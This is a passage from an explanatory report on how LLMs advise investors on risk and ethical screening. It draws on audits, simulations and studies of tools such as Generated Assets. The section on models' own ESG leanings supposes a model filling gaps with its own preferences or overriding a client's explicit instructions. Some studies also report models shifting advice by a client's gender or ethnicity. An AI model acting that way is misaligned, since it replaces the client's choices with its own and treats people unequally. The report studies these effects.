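Agliata and Hasso compared clients who had the same horizon and differed only in their goal. For education, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended less risk than for retirement, while Claude recommended more. Saving for education instead of retirement multiplied the odds of a riskier recommendation by 0.31 with ChatGPT, 0.18 with Gemini and 2.95 with Claude. If a retirement saver had an even chance of being moved up to a riskier portfolio, the chance for an otherwise identical education saver would be about 24%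 with ChatGPT, 15% with Gemini and 75% with Claude. For a house deposit, all three recommended less risk than for retirement, though the difference was only moderate with Claude.

A human adviser could defend either approach to education. University fees fall due on a fixed date, while many people can put off retirement for a year or two if markets are down, so education money arguably needs more protection. But a student can borrow to cover a shortfall, which a retired person usually can't do. Agliata and Hasso didn't ask the models for their reasons, so nobody knows whether Claude's recommendations reflect an argument like this. An adviser could explain the choice to the client, who might disagree, but a client who consults a single model wouldn't find out that there was a choice.

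The audit also looked for effects of gender and ethnicity, which it signalled only through the clients' names. Neither should matter once the financial facts are known. Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and Gemini recommended slightly safer ones to clients with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. For the borderline client, the chance that Gemini would recommend 90% fell from 37% to between 27% and 29%. The evidence for Gemini's ethnicity effect is fairly weak, and the audit can't show that Gemini differs from the other models in this respect. It also can't rule out small effects in models where it found none.

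All three companies have since released newer models, and the audit can't show what those would recommend. An update could change the advice a client gets even if nothing in the client's life had changed.

It also leaves out the hardest part of the invented client's case, which is choosing a risk label for "I don't want big losses", because every profile was already labelled conservative, moderate or aggressive. In parts of the data, the models recommended the portfolio with 30% in equities to every client labelled conservative, whatever the rest of the profile contained. If a program labels the invented client "conservative", they may well get that portfolio despite their 20-year horizon. A "moderate" label could double their share in equities. The wrong label would also distort the weight an optimiser later gives each holding.

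### How the client's wording affects the advice

For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Only about 40% of the investment questions touched on attitudes to risk, so in most cases the model had to guess how much risk the person wanted to take.

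The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. They started with 1,000 imaginary 22-year-olds with no savings. For each year of each person's life, they picked a message written by someone of similar age, income and job status, replaced its figures with the imaginary person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the written answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew random pay changes, job losses and market returns before the next year began.

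The researchers could simulate each imaginary person twice with the same luck, changing only who had written the messages. With messages from people who had scored low on a financial literacy test, wealth at age 60 was $45,878 (4.11%) lower than with messages from high scorers. The low scorers' messages led to slightly more saving, if anything, but the recommended share in risky assets, mostly equities, was 2.35 percentage points lower, which reduced growth over nearly 40 years.

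The dollar figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $26,282, though the percentage gap is clearer. The gap also may not mean worse advice. Equities earn more on average in the simulation, so advice to hold fewer of them leads to less wealth on average, but a person who knows little about investing may want less risk. The result shows that wording changes the portfolio, but judging whether the change is for the worse would require knowing what losses each writer could tolerate and afford.

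Experience with AI mattered too. Messages from people who had never asked an AI for financial advice led to $99,797 (5.71%) less wealth at 60, almost entirely because the AI advised them to save less.

For women's messages, the gap was $59,890, or 4.10%, and the recommended share in risky assets was 3.48 percentage points lower than for men's. To find out why, the researchers took messages that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In these messages, the gap in risky assets was 1.46 percentage points. About two-thirds of it came from what women and men had written, and the rest from the added sentence. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "strategy" and "crypto".

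The label accounts for only about half a percentage point of the gap, or roughly $1,100 on a $200,000 portfolio. Its effect is also the opposite of what the audit found for Claude, which recommended more risk to women. GPT 5.5 showed no detectable difference in the audit. The audit used a newer OpenAI model and stated each client's risk tolerance, and either difference could explain the contrasting results. When the client's tolerance is missing, a model may be more likely to rely on clues such as gender.

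Anastassia Fedyk and three co-authors found that default AI answers overrepresent the investment preferences of young people with high incomes, and that this bias disappears when the prompt describes the investor, according to the University of Mannheim's *Finance Seminar Anastassia Fedyk*. A 45-year-old who types a 13-word prompt without giving their age may therefore get an answer better suited to someone younger and richer.

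In *AI Financial Advice*, a more detailed prompt improved the advice on saving but left the recommended mix of shares and bonds broadly the same. The prompt, written by the researchers, set out the person's finances in full, stated what returns to expect, and told the model to act as a trained professional. The savings advice became less mechanical. With ordinary messages, 30.7% of the recommended savings rates were multiples of 10%, compared with 14.6% with the researchers' prompt. People who lost their jobs also didn't have to cut their spending as sharply.

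In the simulation, the mix of shares and bonds drifted with the market under both kinds of prompt, probably because the advice was usually about where to put new savings and didn't mention the money already invested. If a client puts $120,000 into shares and $80,000 into bonds, and the shares rise by half, shares go from 60% of the account to 69%. The client is then taking more risk without having decided to.

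The study used single messages, but a real client can have a conversation. A good service would ask for the missing facts and add them to the prompt, so that the quality of the advice depended less on how well the client writes. Choukhmane suggests in the MIT Sloan article that better questions may matter as much as better models. A firm can write those questions once and use them for all its clients.

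### Risks that the equity share doesn't show

Two portfolios with 60% in equities can carry very different risks. One might hold thousands of companies around the world, while the other holds six technology companies.

In *Biased echoes*, a study in *PLOS One*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann examined the investments in portfolios that LLMs recommend. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how someone aged 15, 30 or 50, with a low, medium or high appetite for risk, should invest $10,000. They sent each prompt to each model ten times, around mid-2023, and compared the answers with a low-cost global share fund.

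The models invested over 93% in American equities, compared with 59% in the world fund. They put as much as 28% in the three most-traded shares of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund. They put more than half of the money into single shares or actively managed funds. Fees were also higher. A smaller check with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) found the same five problems, and two of them, high fees and concentration in a few industries, were worse.

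Some of these are problems only when compared with the chosen fund. For cautious clients, Copilot put more than 46% of the money into government bonds, which the study scored as a dangerous concentration in one sector. A cautious client might think this was what they had asked for. The heavy investment in recently popular shares is harder to justify, although it mostly affected clients who had asked for a lot of risk.

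Winder and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification. The American share fell to about 80%, and the preference for recently popular shares shrank to a level not significantly different from the world fund's. Asking only to avoid management fees helped much less. Such requests can help clients who already know what a good portfolio looks like, but they are little use to beginners.

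Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected recommendations from 32 LLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, for 64 investor profiles. The profiles differed in risk preference, home country, gender, experience and sustainability preference, so this is one of the few tests of risk advice to include clients' values. The models generally gave suitable advice that took important characteristics into account when setting the level of risk, and the portfolios' past returns matched those of professionally managed ones. Larger models responded better to differences between investors than smaller ones, and general-purpose models did better than those given extra training for a particular use. Fieberg and colleagues found no gender discrimination, but some signs that the models favoured companies from the investor's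 own country.

Schneider and Yilmaz, in *Stock portfolio selection based on risk appetite*, likewise found that ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) adjusted a portfolio's risk to the user's stated appetite. This is compatible with the *PLOS One* results, because a model can correctly give a bold client more risk than a cautious one and still put too many American shares in both portfolios.

These models are all old now, and newer ones may choose better. But *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a 2026 working paper by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, still found poor diversification in the stocks that several LLMs recommended each day. The models tended to recommend large companies whose shares had recently risen, and their choices depended mainly on how much media attention a company received.

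### What people do with the advice, and how humans compare

The evidence so far concerns what models recommend. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) examines what investors did after they began using one. The data come from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The dataset links each investor's questions and the assistant's answers to later trades. Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare portfolio changes among those already using it with changes among those who hadn't started yet.

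Using the assistant raised investment in index funds, relative to individual shares, by 7.6 percentage points. Baldinger also calculated how much expected return people gave up, at their level of risk, by being poorly diversified. That loss shrank by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those who had been least diversified. On a $200,000 portfolio, those reductions are worth about $860 and $2,020 a year in expected return.

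The improvement is substantial, and it was measured in real accounts rather than a simulation. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, adds that the data cover investors' linked accounts at other institutions, so a move from shares at one broker to a fund at another would show up. (Gupta is Baldinger's doctoral supervisor, and Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor.) The main doubt is that some people may have turned to the assistant because they had already decided to tidy up their finances, and they might have bought index funds anyway. Mezzi's customers had also signed up for a wealth management service, so they may not resemble people who ask a chatbot for share tips.

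The studies by Baldinger and by Carlin and colleagues involved different requests, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. An AI asked for shares to buy will list shares, often famous ones, but it may recommend an index fund to someone who asks what to do with their savings. In the simulations in *AI Financial Advice*, too, most of the money in risky assets went into diversified funds. The difference between requests matters for values-based investors because they often have to ask about individual companies. A request for "companies that don't make weapons" could produce a short list of well-known names when the client wanted a broad portfolio without arms makers.

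Baldinger measured diversification at a given level of risk, so the study doesn't show whether the investors were taking the right amount of risk. AI might also help with that for people who own no shares. About a third of the respondents in *AI Financial Advice* held none, but nearly everyone would have invested in shares over their lifetime if they had followed GPT-5.2's advice. The model also recommended keeping some easily accessible cash in 83% of its answers, although only 6% of the respondents had mentioned it. Having cash makes a big loss easier to bear, because a person with several months' spending in the bank is less likely to have to sell shares after prices fall.

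In an online experiment with 374 people, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026, *The double-edged mind*) tested how access to a chatbot affects stock market participation. One group could consult a chatbot, another could use a search engine, and a third had no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. But users could also lead the chatbot to confirm what they already wanted to believe. A client who wants to hear that 90% in equities is perfectly safe can probably get that answer by phrasing the question the right way.

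Human advisers make mistakes about risk too. In Scheld and Stolper's savings bank research, described earlier, the risk tolerance on a client's file depended partly on the adviser's gender. Agliata and Hasso cite work by Linnainmaa and colleagues showing that advisers recommend portfolios that reflect their own beliefs rather than the client's tolerance. So the invented client could say "I don't want big losses" to two advisers at the same bank branch and leave with two different risk profiles. Older software varied too, as FINRA's comparison of seven robo-advisers showed.

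Human advisers do better when the client is clear about risk. In the German mystery shopping study, most of the recommended products matched the risk that the shoppers had asked for. Matching a client's request is a different measure from agreement between models, so we can't compare the two to tell whether people or LLMs are better at working out how much risk a client should take. No study here tested both on the same vague client.

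The firm can record the largest dollar loss the client agreed to, next to the client's own words. If that limit is $30,000 and the client's $200,000 account holds 60% in equities, a 40% fall in shares would cost them $48,000. Anyone who reads the file can then see that the portfolio is too risky for this client, without knowing which adviser or model chose it.

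## Turning a client's words into investment rules

Someone also has to turn the hypothetical client's ethical wishes, "No weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate", into rules a program can apply, even if an adviser has asked follow-up questions. A good rule is precise enough that two people who apply it to the same company reach the same verdict. "No weapons" fails that test because two people could disagree about the aircraft maker with a missile division in the earlier example.

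### What a complete rule contains

A complete rule names the activity. "Weapons" could mean nuclear missiles, all military equipment, or anything that fires a bullet, including a hunting rifle.

An investment rule also states what kind of involvement counts. A company can make weapons, sell them in a shop, supply parts or services to those who make or use them, or finance them with loans. A firm that builds missile guidance systems and one that runs the canteen at an army base are both suppliers, but few clients would object to both.

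Then the rule needs a threshold, usually a share of revenue. Under a 5% limit, a company that earns $400 million of its $10 billion revenue from weapons would pass at 4%, while one that earns $30 million of its $500 million would fail at 6%. Yet the first company sells about 13 times as much weaponry. Revenue also doesn't suit every kind of involvement. For a bank, the rule might use the share of its loans that goes to arms makers or oil producers, and for a power company, the share of its electricity that comes from fossil fuels.

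Whether a company is excluded can also depend on how the rule treats subsidiaries. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue owns 60% of a missile maker, whose $1 billion of sales are part of that total. Weapons make up 10% of revenue if the rule counts all of the missile maker's sales, about 6% if it counts only the parent's share, and nothing if it ignores subsidiaries. With an 8% limit, only the first method excludes the company.

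Some companies don't publish the figure that the rule needs. The rule can exclude them, keep them, or send them to a person to check. A firm can also drop the rule. S&P Dow Jones Indices did this in its *S&P Kensho Indices Methodology Update* (2026), which removed an ESG score screen from two indexes of AI and cyber security companies because scores for smaller companies may be late or unavailable. That is reasonable for an index that aims to capture a theme, but dropping a weapons rule would be a bad choice for a client who asked for no weapons, since it would let in companies that fail the rule as well as those without data.

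Rules can also conflict. If a company makes both wind turbines and military radar, a tilt towards clean energy increases the holding while a weapons screen removes it. The client's "no" suggests that the screen should take priority, but the program needs an explicit rule for this.

A full weapons rule might read: "Exclude any company that earns more than 5% of its revenue from making weapons or supplying parts designed for them. Count all the weapons revenue of any subsidiary it controls. If the figure isn't available, don't buy the company until a person has checked. This rule overrides every tilt."

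The client wrote two words about weapons, but this rule is about fifty words long, so most of its content has to come from someone or something other than the client.

### Five companies and three readings

Five invented companies show how much depends on those extra words. Each makes up 1% of the client's account, or $2,000. Here are three rules that someone could reasonably write from "No weapons, nothing that wrecks the climate":

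- Narrow: exclude companies that make complete weapons, and companies that extract coal, oil or gas.
- Middle: exclude companies that earn more than 10% of their revenue from guns or from the military, and companies that extract fossil fuels or now burn large amounts of them.
- Broad: exclude companies with any revenue from guns or from the military, and companies that extract fossil fuels, burn large amounts of them or finance their extraction.

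| Company | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-engine maker, 15% of revenue from the military | Keep: an engine isn't a complete weapon | Exclude: above 10% | Exclude |
| Cloud computing firm, 1% of revenue from the military | Keep | Keep: below 10% | Exclude: any military revenue counts |
| Retailer, 0.5% of revenue from rifles | Keep: sells guns but doesn't make them | Keep: below 10% | Exclude: any gun revenue counts |
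| Utility that burns gas and is building wind farms | Keep: burns gas but doesn't extract it | Exclude: burns gas now | Exclude |
| Bank that lends to oil producers | Keep | Keep: lending doesn't count | Exclude: finances extraction |
| Money the rule moves | $0 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

The broad rule is the most literal reading of "no" and "nothing", so a program designed to be cautious might apply it. But across a whole share index, it would probably remove most of the big banks and cloud firms. The client's portfolio would then be less diversified, which could make big losses more likely.

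The number of companies a rule excludes is weak evidence of whether the rule is right. A rule against selling guns to the public and lending to oil producers would also exclude two of the five, but they would be the retailer and the bank. A reviewer comparing two rules therefore needs to see the names of the companies each one excludes.

### An LLM that fills in a form

One way to build the software is to have an LLM translate the client's words into a fixed set of named settings, such as "weapons revenue limit: 5%". Ordinary code then applies them. Anyone can read the settings, and the same settings with the same data always produce the same exclusions.

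*OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing LLM portfolio managers, turns a user's description of their risk preference into investment limits. The user can pick "conservative", "balanced" or "aggressive", each of which stands for a set of limits. For a $200,000 portfolio, "conservative" allows up to $10,000 in any one company and keeps $20,000 in cash, while "balanced" allows up to $20,000 in a company and "aggressive" up to $50,000. If the user instead writes a phrase such as "a cautious retiree", an LLM converts it into similar limits and reports its confidence. The system then enforces the limits.

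When the LLM's confidence is low or the request contradicts itself, *OpenPM* flags the problem and applies the balanced limits. That is sensible in an experiment, which has to continue, but with a real client it would be better to stop and ask. Otherwise, a cautious client whose request is unclear could end up with twice as much in a single company as the conservative setting allows.

*PortfolioPilot* (Chan, Ma and Ma, 2026) describes a related system, demonstrated at AAAI, a large AI research conference. The user fills in most of the form. They choose up to eight of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, select forecasting and portfolio models from menus, and enter figures such as trading costs. The system saves these choices in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read.

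The LLM is used when the user wants a strategy that isn't among the preset options. If the user types "create a momentum strategy on large-cap technology stocks with monthly rebalancing" (a momentum strategy buys shares that have recently risen), Anthropic's Claude writes a short program to calculate the weights. *PortfolioPilot* checks that the code is safe to run, and Chan and colleagues also tested that the generated strategies produce valid weights and respect the risk limits. These checks could catch a program that tries to invest 130% of the money, but not one that correctly implements a strategy the user didn't want.

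*PortfolioPilot* saves each run in a history with the model type, list of companies, settings and time. An auditor could start there to find out why an account held a particular company. But the tool is for trying out strategies and has no ethical screening, so it shows how a firm could keep records of a client's rules, not that an LLM can write good ones.

A record helps only if people can understand it. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender*, described earlier, multiplies the LLM's internal representation of the conversation by weights learned in training to produce numbers for traits like risk appetite and tolerance of price swings. A client who saw a risk appetite of 0.37 couldn't tell how much money they might lose or which of their words produced the figure.

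Another option is to let the LLM propose a portfolio freely and correct it afterwards. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) adds a separate step that adjusts the proposed weights until they meet fixed numerical limits, and an auditor can check that step on its own. It could enforce "no more than 5% in one company", but someone would have to turn "nothing that wrecks the climate" into numbers or a list of companies before it could enforce that.

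A fixed set of parameters, like a fixed questionnaire, can't record a preference it has no field for. If no field covers lending at interest, an LLM that fills in the rest perfectly will still leave out a Muslim client's main request.

### Agents that judge each company

Generated Assets, from the American brokerage Public, avoids this problem by not using a form. InvestmentNews' *Tiger-backed Robinhood rival riffs on direct indexing for DIY investors* (2025) describes the first version. Users could ask for a popular fund of Nasdaq companies without the retailer Costco, an example given by Public's co-founder Jannick Malling, or for companies whose chief executives are over six feet tall. Users have been able to invest in the results since November 2025, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025).

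When a user types a prompt, many AI agents (LLM programs that do research on their own) screen thousands of stocks at the same time, according to Public's *A practical guide to prompting Generated Assets* (2026). The user can then remove companies or change the weights with further prompts, and see how the list would have performed in the past.

Public Advisors' *Form ADV Part 2A Firm Brochure* (2026), a disclosure document for clients, gives the fullest account of the tool. The tool shows clients how it interpreted the prompt, how it screened companies, and how each investment on the list fits the criteria. If the invented client reads that the tool excluded "companies that manufacture weapons", they can ask about suppliers before investing. But the brochure doesn't commit the firm to giving a reason for each company that the agents left out. If the cloud firm is missing, the client may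 not learn whether its military contract was the reason.

Public's brochure warns that the data may be wrong or late, that the AI can make things up, that its training may have biased it, and that it may miss "unstated assumptions behind a user's request". It also makes the user responsible for supplying all the relevant context. That is hard for the hypothetical client, who probably doesn't realise that "weapons" is ambiguous. The brochure doesn't describe any step where the tool prompts the user to clarify a vague word.

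The brochure and the help page, *What is Generated Assets?*, also leave out much of what an auditor would want to know. They don't name the models behind the agents, or explain what threshold the agents use when the prompt doesn't give one or how they treat subsidiaries and missing data. They also don't give error rates or say how often the same prompt produces the same companies. Public's *Generated Assets* product page warns that results may vary with each use, but this refers to the performance tests.

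The help page is also vague about the data. It lists company accounts, past performance, growth, industry and "other quantitative and qualitative signals", which may or may not include weapons revenue and emissions. Public describes the tool as a way to screen on "objective criteria", but one example in Axios is a portfolio of "tariff resistant" stocks. Two analysts could easily disagree about which companies are tariff resistant, as they could about which ones wreck the climate.

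Before opening an account, clients answer questions about their goals, risk tolerance and time horizon. Public Advisors uses the answers to assess whether the Generated Assets strategy "in general" fits the client. If it doesn't, the client can still go ahead after confirming that they understand the risks. The brochure doesn't describe a similar check of the particular list of companies, so the invented client could pass the questionnaire and then put all $200,000 into a dozen volatile shares.

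The verdicts can also go out of date. Finance Magnates' *Trim Banks If Fed Cuts Rates* reported at the launch that future versions would rebalance automatically to keep portfolios in line with the original investment idea. Public's *How is my Generated Assets account rebalanced?* describes a more limited process, in which the system trades the account back towards the original portfolio, and doesn't mention reassessing the companies. If the cloud firm's military revenue grew from 1% to 20%, the system would keep buying its shares whenever the holding fell below its target.

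In March 2026, Public updated the brochure to state that these accounts can hold exchange-traded funds as well as shares. A broad fund can easily contain arms makers that aren't named in the client's list, so a complete rule should also cover what the funds own.

Public's direct indexing account is a simpler alternative. The client picks an index and names the stocks to leave out. It costs 0.19% a year, or $380 on $200,000, compared with 0.49%, or $980, for Generated Assets. A list of named companies is very easy to audit, but the client has to know which companies to name. (Public Advisors managed only about $25 million across all its accounts in March 2026, so neither service was large.)

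An auditor can read the threshold on a form and check each holding against it. If agents judge the companies instead, the threshold may be only implicit in thousands of separate judgements. The auditor could try to infer it by submitting invented companies with 1%, 5% and 15% military revenue to see where the verdict changes, but that point might move on the next run. However, agents can handle wishes that no revenue figure captures, such as a client's refusal to own companies that cheat their suppliers.

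A firm can combine the two methods. An LLM drafts the rules, the client approves them, and ordinary code applies every part that has a number. Agents judge only the rest, such as whether the utility's plans for wind power are credible, and save the evidence for each judgment. This takes longer than typing one prompt, but it gives the client a written promise that someone else can check.

### How a model's own leanings can fill the gaps

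If the client doesn't set a threshold, the system has to supply one. A form usually applies a default that its designer chose, while an agent's threshold depends on the model's training. Two models could both follow the client's sentence and still handle the gas-burning utility differently. One that tends to treat climate change as urgent might exclude it, while another might keep it because of the wind farms.

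In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu tested whether models have such leanings by giving them questions from earlier surveys of investors. Some questions came from a worldwide survey of managers of active equity funds by Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, and others from the survey of American retail investors by Giglio and colleagues, described earlier. Li and Yu told each model to answer as a fund manager or a retail investor at the time of the original survey. They asked each question 100 times, on settings that keep the answers as similar as possible. Their text refers to ten models, but the tables list twelve, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral.

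| Question | People | Average of the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared with fund managers** | | |
| Importance of environmental and social performance among six drivers of company value (1 = most important, 6 = least) | 5.01 | 4.63 |
| Materiality of environmental and social issues, meaning how much they affect a company's long-term value (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Expected returns of companies with good records (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 |
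| Expected returns of companies with bad records (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Would not accept any loss of return for better environmental and social performance | 33% | 0% |
| Would accept a loss of up to 0.5 percentage points a year | 23% | 64% |
| Believe that no sacrifice is necessary | 40% | 35% |
| **Compared with retail investors** | | |
| Expected yearly return of an ESG portfolio, compared with the market | 1.93 points lower | 0.20 points lower |
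| Main reason to invest in ESG is that "it is the right thing to do" | 24% | 61% |
| Very or extremely concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% |

The models' and managers' materiality scores differed most on environmental questions. For greenhouse gas emissions, the models' average was 3.41, compared with 2.50 for the managers. Their averages for the treatment of suppliers were close, at 2.36 and 2.31 respectively.

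For a client with $200,000 to invest, the retail investors' forecasts imply that an ESG portfolio would earn $3,860 less than the market in the first year, while the models' forecasts imply a gap of only $400. An LLM that uses similar forecasts to advise people might tell them that a green tilt costs almost nothing. The models also accepted lower returns more readily. Giving up 0.5 percentage points would cost this client $1,000 a year, and a third of the fund managers wouldn't have accepted any loss.

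Li and Yu conclude that LLMs have a strong and uniform pro-ESG orientation, but the averages hide large differences between models. On materiality, GPT-5 scored 2.29, the same as the managers, while GPT-4.1 scored 2.10 and Claude Sonnet 4 2.38. GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher, at 3.62. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked environmental and social performance last of the six drivers every time, lower than the managers ranked it on average.

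Newer models often gave these issues less financial weight than older ones, but the materiality score rose from 2.81 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated values changed less. GPT-5 still chose "it is the right thing to do" in 93% of its answers, and answers from every model in the study expressed high concern about climate change.

The uniformity is also partly a result of the method, since a hundred answers from one model on low-randomness settings are closer to one opinion repeated than to the opinions of a hundred investors. The models disagreed on some questions. When asked how much return they would sacrifice, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered that no sacrifice was necessary, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash always accepted a loss of 0.11 to 0.5 points. As with advice on risk, the result could depend on which model the firm uses.

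### From survey answers to a client's portfolio

These survey answers don't show what a model does when a client gives it explicit instructions. A model that expresses great concern about climate change when playing a fund manager can still buy oil shares for a client who asks for them.

To check whether the assigned roles produced the leaning, Li and Yu removed them for four older GPT models. The average materiality score rose from 2.75 to 2.93, and environmental and social performance moved up the ranking from 4.53 to 3.60. So the roles don't explain the leaning in those models, but this was a survey with no client and no portfolio.

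Li and Yu's evidence from professional analysts is closer to real decisions. They ran AI-detection software on 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, and found AI-written text in 105. They compared the recommendations that the 59 analysts behind those reports made before and after their first such report. The average MSCI ESG score of the companies these analysts recommended buying rose from 4.17 to 4.52. The analysts also became more favourable towards high-scoring companies relative to other analysts who covered the same shares.

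This is suggestive, but 59 analysts is a small group, and they chose when to start using AI. Some may have started just as they began to cover ESG more closely. They were also forming their own opinions without a client's instructions.

Other research that Li and Yu cite suggests that instructions reduce a model's leanings but don't always remove them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that users saw nearly all major LLMs as left-leaning on political topics. Prompting the models to be neutral made the slant seem smaller, but people across the political spectrum still noticed it.

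A model's leaning is therefore most likely to matter where the client has given no instruction. A researcher could test this with the five invented companies. One prompt would say only "No weapons", a second would add "and ignore climate", and a third would instead add "and nothing that wrecks the climate". If a model excluded the utility after the first prompt but not the second, it would be filling a gap with its own preference while obeying explicit instructions. If it excluded the utility after both, it would be overriding the client. Li and Yu's results don't show which would happen.

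### Clients with religious or conservative criteria, or none

A system that treats "ethical" as another word for ESG will misread many clients. A conservative who asks for "companies that share my values" may be happy to own oil producers and arms makers but object to a bank that campaigns on social issues. A model that leans towards ESG could exclude the oil producers and arms makers and buy more of the bank, which is close to the opposite of what the client wants.

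Rules for this client are also harder to write, because campaigning isn't a source of revenue. The rule might count donations, public statements or shareholder votes, and it needs to state which causes matter. An auditor should check whether the system applies the same standard to campaigns on both sides. If it classifies a company's support for one side as politics and support for the other as ordinary good conduct, it will misread conservative clients even if its data is accurate.

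Religious clients can sometimes use established standards, but these differ too. *How Halal Balance-Sheet Screening Sharpens Ethical Investing* (Ismoilov, 2026) compares the limits used by MSCI, S&P and AAOIFI, a standards body for Islamic finance, and finds that the same stock can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose one standard allows debt of up to 30% of a company's value and another allows 33%. A software company with 31% would fail the first, even though it has nothing to do with alcohol or gambling, and pass the second. A Muslim client who asks for "halal shares" therefore needs to choose a standard or name an authority they trust to choose one.

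Halal investing also includes purification, in which investors give away the part of their income that came from forbidden sources. Software that can only keep or exclude a company cannot record this.

For a client who wants ethics left out, the correct rule is an empty list of exclusions and no ESG tilt. The firm should record that as a decision rather than leave the fields blank, because a later version of the software may treat blank fields as missing and fill them with a default. The system can still consider a climate regulation that might hurt a company's profits, because that is a financial judgement, but it shouldn't accept lower expected returns to make the portfolio greener.

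### The client who wants to avoid AI

Some investors now want to exclude AI companies, and this exclusion is one of the hardest rules to write. *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?* (Aylward, 2026) cites a British government survey in which 44% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 24% expected a negative one. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) cites US polling in which opposition to a data centre in people's own community rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later. *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (Investment Week, 2026) reports a study by the fund manager Capital Group in which two thirds of professional investors called the environmental consequences of the AI boom the most significant near-term ESG risk.

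It is hard to define an AI company. MSCI (2026), introducing a set of AI indexes, describes an industry that spans "economically distinct layers", so chip makers, data centre owners and model developers could all count. Another MSCI (2026) index methodology selects companies that adopt AI in their own operations, which is a much wider group. A rule against developing AI might exclude only the cloud firm from the five invented companies, while a rule against using it could exclude all five, since the other four probably use AI somewhere. Revenue thresholds don't help much, because a bank that uses AI to assess loans doesn't report "AI revenue".

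Knowing why a client objects to AI would narrow the rule. A client worried about electricity and water use might exclude owners of large data centres, while one worried about job losses might care more about companies that replace staff with AI. A client who fears that people will lose control of powerful AI might exclude only the developers of the most advanced models.

Even that last rule would divide ethical investors. Ellmen reports that the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought $7.5 million of shares in Anthropic in 2024 because they thought its mission fitted their own. Many ESG funds also hold large amounts of technology shares, partly because the industry seemed to their managers to raise few ESG problems. A client who wants to avoid AI could therefore end up with more of it if the system responds to their ethical concerns by buying an ESG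 fund.

A client who objects to AI on principle may not want an LLM to choose their investments either, so the firm should ask before it runs the prompt.

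## Deciding which companies meet the rules

Suppose the client has approved a clear rule that excludes any company earning more than 5% of its revenue from weapons. The software still has to find out how much each company earns from weapons, and many companies don't publish that figure. A wrong figure can leave an arms maker in the account or remove a company the client would have been happy to own. The second mistake is especially hard to notice, because a company that isn't in the account doesn't appear on the client's statement.

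A firm can look for the facts in several places, and each has its own weaknesses:

| Source | What it can tell the firm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Debts, emissions and policies | The company writes them, usually once a year, and decides much of what goes in |
| Revenue breakdowns | The share of sales from an activity | An "aerospace" division may sell both airliners and missiles, so someone has to estimate the split |
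| ESG ratings | One provider's overall judgement of a company | A good score on one topic can hide a bad score on another |
| Controversy records | Accusations, fines and scandals | Famous companies get more press coverage, and some accusations are old or false |
| Text read by an LLM | Facts buried in long documents | The model can miss a figure, copy it from the wrong row or make one up |

### Old, missing and misplaced data

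Data that was correct when published can be out of date by the time a firm uses it. Suppose a maker of aircraft parts buys a missile company in January 2026. Its annual report for 2026 comes out in March 2027, and a data provider adds the new figures that June. For 17 months, the screen would pass the company based on its old figures. A firm can shorten the gap by watching the news for takeovers, but then someone has to estimate the weapons revenue until the company reports it.

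A company with missing data can pass a screen without anyone deciding that it should. In common data-analysis software, a blank does not count as greater than 5, so a program that excludes companies with weapons revenue above 5% will keep a company whose figure is blank.

The same default for missing data can be strict or lenient, depending on the question. *ESGLens* (2026) describes how the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells ESG data, codes answers to yes-or-no questions. A yes counts as 1, while a no and a blank both count as 0. On whether a company has a human rights policy, a blank counts against the company. But if a screen used the same coding for "Does the company make landmines?", a company with a blank answer would appear not to make them.

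Emissions data are often missing from company reports. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) looked for greenhouse gas emissions in 139 corporate reports, many from smaller companies. They accepted only company-wide totals, in absolute amounts and standard categories, and found none in 69 of the reports. A climate screen that passed every company with missing data would have cleared the companies behind about half of these reports without a usable emissions total.

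The software can also attach good data to the wrong company. Suppose Alder Systems Inc. makes missiles and Alder Systems plc makes accounting software. A program that matches companies by name could bar the software company and buy shares in the missile maker. Standard codes such as the ISIN, which identifies a particular share, and the LEI, which identifies a legal entity, help prevent this. But news stories rarely include these codes, and a story may name only a subsidiary, so the investment firm also needs an up-to-date record of which companies own which subsidiaries.

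### One company, two Shariah verdicts

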